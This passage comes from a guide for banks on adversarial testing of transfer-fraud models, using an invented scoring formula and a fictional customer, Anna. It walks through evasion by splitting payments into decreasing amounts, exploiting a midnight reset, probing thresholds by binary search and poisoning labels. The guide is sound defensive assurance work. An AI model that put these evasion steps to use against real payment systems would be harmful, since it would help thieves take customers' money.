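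OWASP also asks testers to decide in advance which inputs are feasible. It suggests using domain-specific rules or numerical limits on how much an input may change. For payments, the control table is usually a better guide than a numerical limit, because a thief can easily cut an amount by €1,500 but can't make Anna's account one day older.

### The baseline

The bank first needs to know how the model performs on undisguised payments. Suppose the testers replay 250 known frauds from outside the training data and the model catches 200. They use those 200 for the evasion test, because they can't tell whether a disguise works on a fraud the model already misses. They also replay genuine payments to count the false alarms.

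Some of the 200 will have scored barely above the threshold, so almost any change could make them pass. To allow for this, the testers can make a second set with random changes to the amounts and times. If 10% of those pass and 30% of the carefully disguised frauds pass, the careful disguise accounts for about 20 of the 30 percentage points.

The records of known fraud leave out cases that nobody reported. Testers can add invented frauds of types missing from the records, but should report those results separately.

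### Looking for disguises

The testers first try to evade the model by hand. Fraud analysts and penetration testers list the tricks that criminals already use, such as splitting the amount, waiting until Anna's usual hours or using an older mule account, and the testers apply each one to the 200 frauds. Simple tricks also work against other kinds of detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fake websites that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, and the attackers had used methods such as cropping or blurring images, not optimisation.

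In a surrogate test, the testers must train the surrogate only on data that the imagined thief could plausibly get, and they must fix the surrogate's design before they see the target model's outputs. If they build ten surrogates and report only the most successful, they will overstate what a thief with one attempt could do.

In a limited trial-and-error test, the tester sees only what a customer would see and loses an account after each blocked transaction, as the simulated fraudster does in Lunghi and colleagues' work. Before the test, the bank should set the number of accounts and attempts based on what a gang could afford.

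This limit matters because many published attacks need more attempts than a thief is likely to have. OWASP's *Input threats* estimates that evading a model without knowledge of it takes thousands of queries, though an attack prepared entirely on a surrogate model needs none. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries at one a minute would take about 167 hours. An attacker with 20 accounts, each under its own limit, could finish in just over eight hours, so testers should check for limits across accounts as well as on each one.

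Finally, a tester with full knowledge of the model looks for the worst case. OWASP puts this test first where it is relevant, and lets testers skip the other tests once they find a feasible input with unacceptable results. That order doesn't suit a fraud model well, because the bank would learn that a weakness exists but not whether a thief with a few stolen logins could find it.

OWASP's pass mark also needs adjusting. A system fails if testers find feasible inputs with an unacceptable impact, though OWASP notes that serious harm may require a series of such inputs. Every fraud model lets some fraud through, so the bank has to define "unacceptable" before the test. In the next example, Anna's bank sets the limit at €1,500 in fraud from one account in any 24 hours.

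### Five payments that all pass

Suppose the bank uses this invented model:

*z* = −6 + 1.2 × (amount/500) + 2 × (new payee) + 1.5 × (new device) + 0.5 × (earlier payments that day)

The amount is in euros, and each "new" feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank treats payees and devices as new for a week. It blocks a payment when *z* is 0 or more, which corresponds to a fraud score of 0.5 or more in a logistic regression.

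A thief with Anna's login tries to send €2,000 to a new payee from a new device. The model gives *z* = −6 + 4.8 + 2 + 1.5 = 2.3, and the bank blocks the payment.

A tester who knows the formula can calculate which amounts would pass. After *k* earlier payments that day, the amount must be below (2.5 − 0.5*k*) × 500/1.2.

| Payment | Earlier payments that day | Amount must be below | Total stays below |
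|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | €1,041.67 | €1,041.67 |
| 2 | 1 | €833.33 | €1,875.00 |
| 3 | 2 | €625.00 | €2,500.00 |
| 4 | 3 | €416.67 | €2,916.67 |
| 5 | 4 | €208.33 | €3,125.00 |

All five payments pass, and the thief takes almost €3,125, more than the €2,000 that the bank blocked. A sixth payment would fail whatever its amount. The model uses the number of earlier payments but not their amounts.

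This result depends on a correct replay copy. If the copy didn't update the number of earlier payments, it would pass five payments of almost €1,042 each, and the testers would report a loss of about €5,208 that couldn't happen.

A thief who doesn't know the formula can get close by trial and error. The bank blocks a €2,000 payment from the first account. On the second, €1,000 passes and another €1,000 fails. On the third, €1,000 and €800 pass, but another €800 fails. The thief guesses that each payment should be €200 smaller than the last and sends €1,000, €800, €600, €400 and €200 from the fourth account. All five pass. After 11 attempts on four accounts, the thief has stolen €5,800 and found a method that takes €3,000 a day from an account.

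The bank can fix the model by replacing the amount with the day's running total, including the new payment. One payment of just under €1,042 still passes. Any second payment then fails, because it would pass only if the day's total stayed below €833. Splitting the money no longer helps, so the thief can take no more than that first payment in a day, which is within the bank's limit.

The fix can also block honest customers' payments. Suppose Anna uses her usual phone to pay €1,200, €900 and €300 to three people she has paid before. Under the old model, the third payment gets *z* = −4.28 and passes easily. The new model uses the running total of €2,400, which gives *z* = 0.76, and the bank blocks the €300 payment.

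The testers replay a month of genuine payments through both versions to find out how often this happens. If the old model blocks 400 of 200,000 genuine payments and the new one blocks 640, the fix adds 240 false alarms a month. The bank could apply the running total only to payments to new payees, and count only money sent to new payees that day. The thief's limit would stay the same, and Anna's three payments would pass. A customer who pays two new builders on one day might still have a payment blocked.

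### Poisoning on an offline copy

To test poisoning, the testers copy the training data to a computer with no route back to the live system. They train one model on the ordinary data and another on the same data plus, say, 100 disguised frauds labelled "genuine". They then score the same new frauds with both models, using identical customer histories. This comparison separates the effect of retraining from the effect of a changed customer history, which the Milan experiments couldn't do.

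Training often involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can differ. The testers should train each version several times with different random starting points. They can then repeat the test with 10 and 1,000 mislabelled frauds to see how many a gang would need to have a clear effect.

The test should follow the bank's real timetable for labels. If the bank waits 60 days before it uses a payment for training, the testers should correct the labels on payments that customers would probably have reported by then. They should also check whether staff could find the mislabelled payments and rebuild a clean model from saved data.

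### Leaks and failures

A leakage test starts with what outsiders can observe, including messages, error codes, requests for extra checks and response times. The testers send pairs of payments that differ in one respect, such as whether the payee is new, and compare the responses. Someone without access to the internal logs then tries to work out why the bank declined each payment.

If the scoring service returns exact scores, five well-chosen payments are enough to copy the invented model, because it has four weights and a constant. A thief who sees only approvals and declines could find the €1,042 limit to within €10 in eight attempts, by starting with a range of €0 to €2,000 and halving it each time. Each attempt would have to be the first payment of the day on an account, and the thief could lose that account if the payment is declined.

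The testers should also check whether the bank notices the probing. OWASP recommends logs that connect each request with the user, model version and output, so staff can reconstruct a series of attempts. It adds that request limits may be unsuitable for real-time fraud detection if they interfere with a strict time limit. In that case, the bank could count attempts outside the scoring step, for instance at login.

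For the failure checks, the testers make each service that scoring depends on slow or unavailable in the replay copy. They start with a time-out, where the score doesn't arrive within the limit. The bank then has to pass the payment, hold it or fall back on simple rules. Passing it avoids inconveniencing honest customers, but it also lets a thief's payments through unscored whenever scoring is slow. The testers record which payments pass, whether the bank scores them later and whether it can still recall the money.

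A missing feature can be harder to notice than a missing score. In the invented model, a €1,600 payment to a new payee from a new device gets *z* = 1.34, so the bank blocks it. If the device service fails and the program enters 0 for the new-device feature, *z* falls to −0.16 and the payment passes. The logs may show only a customer using a familiar device.

The testers then check whether an outsider could cause the failure. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to query a model, but researchers developed these attacks for neural networks that process images or language. In a small payment model, a slow search through a long customer history seems a more likely weakness. The testers should test for it only on the copy, because overloading the live system could stop real payments.

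### Adding the rules and the analysts

Testing the model alone shows how much the bank depends on its other defences. Suppose 60 of the 200 disguised frauds pass the model. The testers then add the live rules, which stop 25 of the 60, so 35 get through automatically. The other 165 go to analysts, who recognise 155 as fraud and release ten by mistake, so 45 of the 200 frauds get through in total.

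Adding analysts increased the number from 35 to 45 in this example. The bank still needs them, because they also release genuine payments. But a test that ended with the automatic decision would have missed those ten frauds, along with any that analysts discovered later after noticing a pattern across several accounts.

To keep the test realistic, only a few managers know about it, and they mix the test cases into a queue of ordinary ones. When an analyst calls "the customer", a member of the test team answers. The managers should limit the number of test cases so that real victims don't wait longer for help.

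### What to measure

Carminati and colleagues measured success rates and losses. A bank's own test needs to record both, along with the thief's effort and the cost of the fix.

| Measure | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Newly passing frauds | Share of frauds caught in the baseline that pass after the disguise | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| Money before the first block | Total taken from one account before the bank first blocks a payment | €0, €1,000 and €1,800 on the first three accounts; €3,000 on the fourth, with no block |
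| Attempts and accounts | Number of each used before the thief finds a method that meets the goal | 11 attempts, four accounts |
| Time to detection | Time from the first successful fraud on an account until the bank recognises it | Median of 26 hours |
| Added false alarms | Extra genuine payments blocked after the fix, on the same past data | 240 in 200,000 |

If the bank never detects some of the frauds, an average time to detection based only on the detected ones will make the bank look faster than it is. The testers should report the undetected frauds separately and, when calculating the median, treat their detection times as longer than the duration of the test.

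The results also depend on which frauds the testers happened to choose. One way to show this uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For an observed share *p* in *n* independent trials, with *c* = 1.96, the interval is

[*p* + *c*²/(2*n*) ± *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *c*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *c*²/*n*).

For 60 successes in 200 trials, *p* is 30% and the interval runs from about 24% to 37%. If the bank had decided to accept a success rate of no more than 35%, this test wouldn't show with much confidence that the model met the standard.

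The formula assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose the 200 trials were five payments from each of 40 accounts, and the five always passed or failed together. The testers would then have only 12 successes in 40 independent trials, and the interval would widen to about 18% to 45%. Carminati and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results to make them less dependent on the choice of victims. A bank can do the same and report how much the results vary between runs.

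### Reporting a finding and testing the fix

"The fraud model is vulnerable to adversarial attacks" isn't a usable finding, because nobody could repair the model or repeat the test from it. A better version for Anna's bank would be:

A thief with a stolen login and a new device can take just under €3,125 from one account in a day by sending five payments of decreasing size. The bank's limit is €1,500. The model counts earlier payments but ignores their total value. A tester who did not know the formula found a similar method in 11 attempts on four accounts. The tests used the model alone, without rules or analysts.

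The testers attach the model version, threshold, starting histories and exact payments so that others can reproduce the result. They also suggest a fix and state what a retest would have to show, such as a loss below €1,500 in any 24 hours and no more than 250 added false alarms a month.

The retest starts with the same five payments, which should no longer all pass. A developer could meet that requirement by blocking only this exact pattern, so the testers must also try new frauds, and at least one of them must know how the fix works. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing attacks for the specific defence, and cite researchers who got past 13 published defences this way.

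In the invented example, a tester who knows about the running total would notice that it resets at midnight. Two payments of just under €1,042, at 23:55 and 00:05, would both pass and take almost €2,083 in ten minutes. That exceeds the bank's limit, so the first fix fails the retest. The bank can track the number and total value of payments over the past 24 hours instead of the calendar day.

This closes the gap at midnight, but a patient thief could still take almost €1,042 a day, or about €7,292 in a week, if nobody noticed. The bank may accept that risk because Anna has a week to spot the missing money, or it may add a check on the weekly total. Either way, it has to replay the genuine payments again, because each change to the fix can block different customers.

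If 20 of 200 new disguised frauds get past the model after the fix, the rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 15%. That is a clear improvement on 30% if the testers used equally demanding disguises both times and the trials were independent.

### What a clean result doesn't prove

If none of the 200 disguised frauds passes, the Wilson interval for the pass rate still reaches about 1.9%, so a gang that made 10,000 similar attempts might succeed up to 190 times. If only 20 were tested and none passed, the interval would reach about 16%.

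Those figures apply only to the kinds of disguise tested. A clean result may mean that the model is strong, or that the testers lacked imagination, used a poor surrogate or stopped too early. OWASP warns that standard tools often contain only published attacks, so testers who rely on them may also miss weaknesses. Testers can check the test by running the same attacks on a deliberately weakened copy of the model. If the attacks fail there too, the test probably couldn't have found a weakness in the real model.

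The result also applies only to the model version, threshold and set of rules that were tested. After the next retraining, a payment that used to be blocked may get through, even if nobody has poisoned the data.

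## Adding the test to a bank's existing assurance work

A clean result may no longer hold after the bank retrains its model, so someone has to repeat the test. Anna's bank already pays for penetration tests and model validation, and extending that work is easier than starting a new programme. The bank still has to decide who runs the test, when to repeat it and who acts on the result.

The asset manager BlackRock added AI risks to its existing programmes for information security, suppliers and models, according to QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark*. In *Trust is good, understanding is better*, KPMG consultants Nern, Hupfauer and Krautwald (2025) argue that the test procedures under DORA also suit AI systems, but that firms should expand and tailor them. Their examples, such as system prompts, come from language models.

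Neither source explains where a fraud-model test belongs in a bank's assurance work. The comparison of possible places for it, the scope clause, the severity bands and the versions for small and large banks are therefore proposals, and no supervisor has endorsed them.

### Four places for the test

| | Clause in the annual penetration test | Module in model validation | Scenario in a threat-led test | Separate exercise by a joint team |
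|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong for systems, weaker for the model | Strong, if validators can hold back a model | Strongest, because the management body approves the scope | Weak without a senior sponsor |
| Skills | Breaking into systems | Statistics and data | Imitating criminals covertly | All of these, if the bank can free the staff |
| Independence | High | High, if validators don't report to the developers | High | Mixed, because some members test their own work |
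| Realism | High for intruders, low for thieves with a stolen login | Good for scores, but without analysts | Highest, but with few attempts | High, if the copy includes rules and analysts |
| Risk to customers | Low to moderate | Very low | Highest | Low on a copy |
| Best suited to | Hosting systems, data flow and interfaces | The model's decisions | An attack that crosses all three levels | Decisions together with rules and analysts |

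The annual penetration test is the easiest place to cover the hosting systems and the data flow. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), by the testing firm Schellman, suggests that companies with quarterly or annual tests can test their AI at the same time. For companies that train their own models, Schellman recommends examining the training data, possible data leaks and the models' resistance to targeted attacks. At Anna's bank, a tester could try to change the blocking threshold, edit an analyst's label or collect exact scores.

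The usual payment checks won't test the fraud model's decisions. OWASP's *Test Payment Functionality*, part of a guide to testing websites, describes how to test whether a payment function's business logic is robust. For example, a tester might discover that a transfer of minus €50 adds money to the sender's account. Five valid transfers of decreasing size don't break that logic, so these checks won't show whether the model flags them.

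Validators already have the model and the labelled payments, and they can replay thousands of disguised frauds without affecting customers. They may know little about how criminals work, but fraud analysts can tell them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. A validation team could therefore borrow a security tester and remain responsible for the result.

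A threat-led test is the best way to find out whether fraud analysts and security staff notice the same attack. The bank could set this flag: "Take more than €1,500 from a bank-controlled account in 24 hours, through the customer app and without changing any bank system." The last condition stops testers from avoiding the model by inserting a transfer after the scoring step. But so few payments give only a rough estimate of how often disguised fraud gets through. If three of ten pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 11% to 60%, and the next threat-led test may be three years away.

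A joint team combines fraud analysts, modellers and security testers, who often work separately. The credit card website CardRates cites a report by Mastercard and Datos Insights in which 60% of fraud leaders said they don't learn of a cyber breach until fraud losses start. Mastercard has an interest in this finding because it sells threat intelligence to card issuers. But if the figure is roughly right, many fraud teams are defending against stolen data that their security colleagues may already know about.

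The joint exercise is probably the best way to run the first test, because someone has to build the replay copy and invent the first disguises. Validators can then take over both and repeat the test. The annual penetration test can cover the hosting systems and interfaces, and the threat-led test can check the whole chain every three years.

### A scope clause

A clause like the following would tell a contractor what to test. The model, limits and figures are invented.

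> The testers will test version 7.2 of the transfer-fraud model, including its feature calculations, its threshold and the fixed rules that run beside it. They may change the amount, time, number and payee of fraudulent payments within the limits in the attached control table. They may also try to copy the model from responses that a customer can see, and add up to 1,000 mislabelled frauds to a separate copy of the training data. They will work in the replay copy. If the head of payments agrees in writing, they may also send up to 20 live transfers, worth no more than €2,000 in total, between the bank-owned accounts on the attached list. They will not use customers' accounts, contact customers, change live labels or overload live services. They will stop if a test payment leaves the listed accounts or delays a genuine payment. The model must meet two conditions to pass. A tester without inside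 knowledge, using no more than 20 accounts, must be unable to take more than €1,500 from any account in 24 hours. Of 200 frauds on separate accounts that the model catches undisguised, no more than 28 may get through after disguise. The testers will report all attempts, and will report separately what a tester with full knowledge achieved.

The limit is 28 because the bank wants to be reasonably sure that fewer than 20% of such frauds pass. With 28 passes in 200 independent trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is 19.5%, and with 29 it is just above 20%. A bank that can run only 50 trials would have to allow a smaller percentage of passes to have the same confidence.

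Before any test of AI, Schellman recommends asking what the worst outcome would be for the system being tested. For a fraud model, the answer is usually an amount of money, in this case the €1,500 limit.

### Who does what

| Group | Its job | What it should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud operations | Describe current criminal methods, handle the test cases, estimate losses | Deciding whether the model passed |
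| Security | Arrange permission, protect the replay copy, test the hosting systems and interfaces, keep the vulnerability register | Closing a finding about the model's decisions without a retest |
| Model validation | Set the baseline and pass mark, check that disguised payments are possible, judge the result, update the model inventory | Designing the fix |
| Internal audit | Check that tests took place when they should have, that the evidence supports the results and that overdue findings reached senior management | Running the test |

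The model's developers build the replay copy and repair the model. The testers should interview them because they know its weak points best, but the developers shouldn't assess their own work. A committee's recommendations on AI in finance, published by India's central bank (the RBI), apply the same principle to product approval by keeping evaluators independent of developers.

Fraud managers want lower losses but also fewer alerts for their staff to check. If they set the pass mark, they could choose one that avoids an inconvenient fix. They should still have a say in which fix the bank chooses, because their analysts will deal with the extra false alarms.

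Internal audit's role is limited because the Federal Reserve says that auditors generally assess whether the bank manages model risk rigorously and don't repeat development or validation. An auditor at Anna's bank might pick one retraining, ask for the report of the test that followed it and check that the model version in the report matches the one in use. The RBI's committee also recommends letting auditors and supervisors see the findings and the steps taken to address them.

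### One finding in two records

Suppose the testers find the weakness described earlier, in which five transfers of decreasing size take just under €3,125 from one account in a day. The bank can enter it in both the security team's and the validators' records, under the same number. If only the security team records it, the team may close it after one successful fix, and the next retraining could bring it back unnoticed. The validators, on their own, may leave it as a "known limitation" without a deadline.

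| | Vulnerability register | Model inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | FR-014: five transfers evade the daily limit | Transfer model 7.2 ignores the total value of earlier payments; see FR-014 |
| Detail | Exact payments, with restricted access | Affected features and versions, without the payments |
| Severity | High, provisional | High, provisional |
| Action | Add a 24-hour total within 30 days | Limit transfers to new payees to €1,500 a day until the retest |
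| Closing the entry | When the retest meets the pass mark | The weakness stays listed, and the bank retests it in every new version |

Severity scales for ordinary software flaws tend to reflect how much access an intruder gains. That suits this finding poorly, because the thief gains no access beyond Anna's login. The bank can use the money at risk instead:

money at risk = *n* × *a*,

where *n* is the number of accounts a gang could plausibly use before the bank reacts and *a* is the most it could take from each. If the fraud team expects a gang to have 20 stolen logins, the money at risk is 20 × €3,125 = €62,500. Anna's bank might call anything below €10,000 low, up to €50,000 medium, up to €250,000 high and more than that critical. The finding is therefore high.

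That rating is provisional because the testers attacked the model alone. If the live rules stop the series on eight of the 20 accounts, the money at risk falls to €37,500 and the severity to medium. The bank could avoid this correction by waiting for a whole-system test before rating the finding, but it could lose weeks in which it might have limited transfers.

The inventory also helps the bank find the same weakness in other models. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider risk across models as well as in each one, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions. If the card-fraud model uses the same program to count earlier payments, the finding FR-014 may apply to it too.

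If criminals are already using the weakness, the bank has an incident as well as a finding. The RBI committee's examples of AI incidents include criminals using new methods to get around fraud models. BaFin suggests labelling incidents that involve AI systems, which would let Anna's bank count how often criminals exploited a weakness its testers had already found.

### When to repeat the test

The RBI's committee recommends "red teaming", its term for adversarial testing, at least every six months for medium- and high-risk AI, and at least before deployment for low-risk AI. It also lists events that should lead to another test. These recommendations aren't binding or specific to fraud models.

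| Trigger | What Anna's bank would run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First use | The full test, before launch | Adapted from the RBI committee |
| Major retrain | The full evasion test, before release | RBI committee, for major model updates |
| New features | A new control table and disguises aimed at those features | Proposal |
| New payment channel | A new control table, leakage checks and a whole-system test | Adapted from the RBI committee, for a changed operating environment |
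| Unexplained rise in losses | A search of recent payments, then a test of the suspected method | Proposal |

A yearly test doesn't suit a model that is retrained often. If Anna's bank retrains every month and tests only January's version, it will use 11 versions a year that nobody has attacked. Testing every six months still leaves 10. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes, which supports a more flexible schedule.

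A full test every month would be too much work, but the bank can save disguised payments from earlier tests and replay them automatically after each retraining. Suppose it has saved 200. Version 7.2 lets 12 of them through and version 7.3 lets 23 through, which is still within the limit of 28. Both versions received the same payments, so the bank can see which decisions changed. Version 7.3 lets through 14 frauds that 7.2 blocked, and blocks three that 7.2 let through.

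If the retraining had only reshuffled borderline cases, each of the 17 changes would be equally likely to go either way. If the changes were also independent, the chance of at least 14 favouring the thief would be

[C(17,14) + C(17,15) + C(17,16) + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 834/131,072 ≈ 0.6%,

where C(17,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 changes out of 17. The result is unlikely to be an accident, so the bank should treat this as a major retrain even if the developers changed nothing but the data. If it runs a full test whenever this probability falls below 1%, chance alone should cause no more than about one unnecessary test every eight years.

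The saved payments become less useful for testing if developers train the model on them. The validators should keep some of them secret from the developers and replace some after every full test.

Losses are also an unreliable trigger, because a bank doesn't see fraud that customers never report. The RBI's committee suggests that people check a sample of AI decisions, for example 1%, to detect a model that is getting worse without a visible fault. A yearly test date is still useful as a backstop, since criminals can change their methods while the model stays the same.

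If a gang is stealing money today, holding back a retrained model for a full test could do more harm than releasing it early. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Anna's bank could replay the saved payments in an hour, release the model and cap transfers to new payees until the validators finish.

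### When a supplier runs the model

A bank remains responsible for a model it buys. In Singapore, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a financial firm is as accountable for third-party AI as for its own. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* reports that an industry handbook there asks firms to assess AI-specific risks when they take on a third party's product. It is best to agree on testing before signing the contract, while the bank can still choose another supplier.

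For technology services that support critical or important functions, DORA requires the contract to give the bank and its supervisor audit rights. BaFin recommends extending those rights to subcontractors, so that the bank can see relevant AI logs, training environments and security measures. A right to inspect records doesn't necessarily include permission to attack the model. The bank should ask for that separately, along with:

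- advance notice of each new version and of changes to the features
- a test environment with the same model, feature calculations and history updates as the live service
- permission to run adversarial tests there, and a small number on the live service
- a deadline for repairing serious findings, and the right to retest

Notice of model changes is particularly important. BaFin warns that unannounced changes to a third party's model make testing harder. Its warning is about generative AI, but a bank that rents a fraud model could face the same problem and end up relying on test results for a version no longer in use.

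A test environment can also give misleading results if it doesn't update the customer's history. The bank can check by sending two identical payments a minute apart. If the model uses recent payments and both get exactly the same score, the history probably isn't updating.

Many suppliers will prefer to send a report. The bank should ask which version the supplier tested, what the testers knew, how many attempts they made, and how many frauds the model missed before and after the testers disguised them. It should also ask for the number of false alarms and the result of any retest. A certificate stating only that the model is "robust" does not include these details. The bank could take headings for its request from the BSI catalogue.

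The bank can learn something through its own payment channels even if the supplier refuses to help. If the contract allows it, the bank can send transfers between its own accounts and record which ones pass, which messages appear and what scores the supplier returns. If the supplier trains one model on data from many banks, it must be able to remove these test payments from the training data, or they could slightly distort the model for other banks.

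Card companies have sold similar tests. *Mastercard Launches Threat Scan to Assess Bank Fraud Exposure* (Saidam, 2019) describes a service that imitates known criminal transactions and shows how a card issuer's authorisation system responds. Issuers could run the scans against their own systems, according to American Banker's *Mastercard adds threat-scanning tool for issuers*. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported in *Mastercard* that the service started with about 500 scenarios.

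Threat Scan is a useful precedent for testing a bank through its normal payment route, but it has limits as a test of a fraud model. Its scenarios come from known fraud, and Saidam doesn't mention a tester who adapts to each response. A test of authorisation may also miss the model at a bank that scores card payments just after authorising them. Mastercard announced the service in 2019, so a bank would have to ask what it covers now.

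Visa's Payment Threats Lab examines a client's processing, business logic and configuration settings for errors that could create vulnerabilities. By that description, its work is closer to testing the data flow and interfaces than to testing the model's decisions.

### A small bank and a large one

The US model-risk guidance applies to all community banks, subject to its limitations (OCC, 2026). The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter less to smaller banks, unless they have many or complex models. A small bank that processes payments for several financial apps might need more than the minimum version of the test.

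| | Minimum for a small bank with a bought-in model | Fuller version for a large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Team | One fraud analyst and one security contractor, with an outside reviewer | Joint team for the first test, then model validation |
| Environment | Supplier's test environment or the bank's own accounts | Replay copy with rules and a queue for analysts |
| Evasion | 30 disguised frauds based on known criminal methods | At least 200 per type of theft, with surrogate and full-knowledge tests |
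| Poisoning | Check who can change labels; ask the supplier about retraining | Train models with and without mislabelled frauds |
| Hosting and interfaces | Clause in the annual penetration test | The same clause, plus a scenario in the threat-led test |
| Timing | Twice a year and after each major supplier update | Saved attacks after every retrain; full test on a trigger or after a year |
| Records | One list of findings, linked to the supplier contract | Vulnerability register and model inventory |

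The small version can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't show that the model is strong. If the model catches all 30 disguised frauds, the 95% interval for the share it would miss still reaches about 11%. The result is even less certain if several of the payments come from the same account.

A small bank without a working test environment can start with a written review. An analyst can list what a thief with a stolen login could change, compare the list with the supplier's description of the model's features, and ask the supplier how the model handles split payments. This takes a day or two and doesn't measure the model's performance, but it may show which ten payments are worth sending first when testing begins.

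### Cost, skills and duplicated work

The cost objection is strongest for the first test. Suppose a joint team at a large bank needs 120 working days at €800 a day, for a total of €96,000. A weakness like FR-014 puts €62,500 at risk, so the test would have to prevent two such thefts to pay for itself. A later test using the same copy might take 15 days and cost €12,000. It would be worthwhile if it had at least a 19% chance of preventing one theft of that size. This estimate ignores any money the bank recovers and the cost of extra false alarms.

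For the small bank, six days at €600 a day would cost €3,600, a little more than the thief could take from one account in a day. These prices are invented, and each bank should replace them with its own. If a model handles only small payments under a firm daily limit, too little money may be at risk to justify further testing with a surrogate model.

If a bank lacks people with the right skills, simplifying the test is better than skipping it. A fraud analyst can split payments or change their timing without knowing how to calculate a gradient, and a validator who can't break into a server can still measure the results. BaFin notes that cooperation between IT and business departments becomes more important when firms use AI. If nobody can build a surrogate model, the report should record that the testers didn't try attacks that rely on one.

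The objection about duplicated work has industry support. When the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) drafted AI guidelines, ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, asked it to rely on its existing technology-risk rules. ASIFMA wanted to avoid "parallel, duplicative processes" and wanted new governance structures only where absolutely necessary. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, MAS issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026, with requirements that take effect in 2027 and 2028.

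ASIFMA's argument is a reason to use existing teams and records, as Anna's bank does when it divides the work. Duplication would become a problem if the penetration testers, validators and threat-led team each invented their own 200 disguised frauds. The bank can avoid this by running the large evasion test once and giving the other teams the results. The penetration testers can then concentrate on whether an intruder could change the threshold. The threat-led team can take two or three disguises that got past the copy, try them on the live system and see whether anyone notices.
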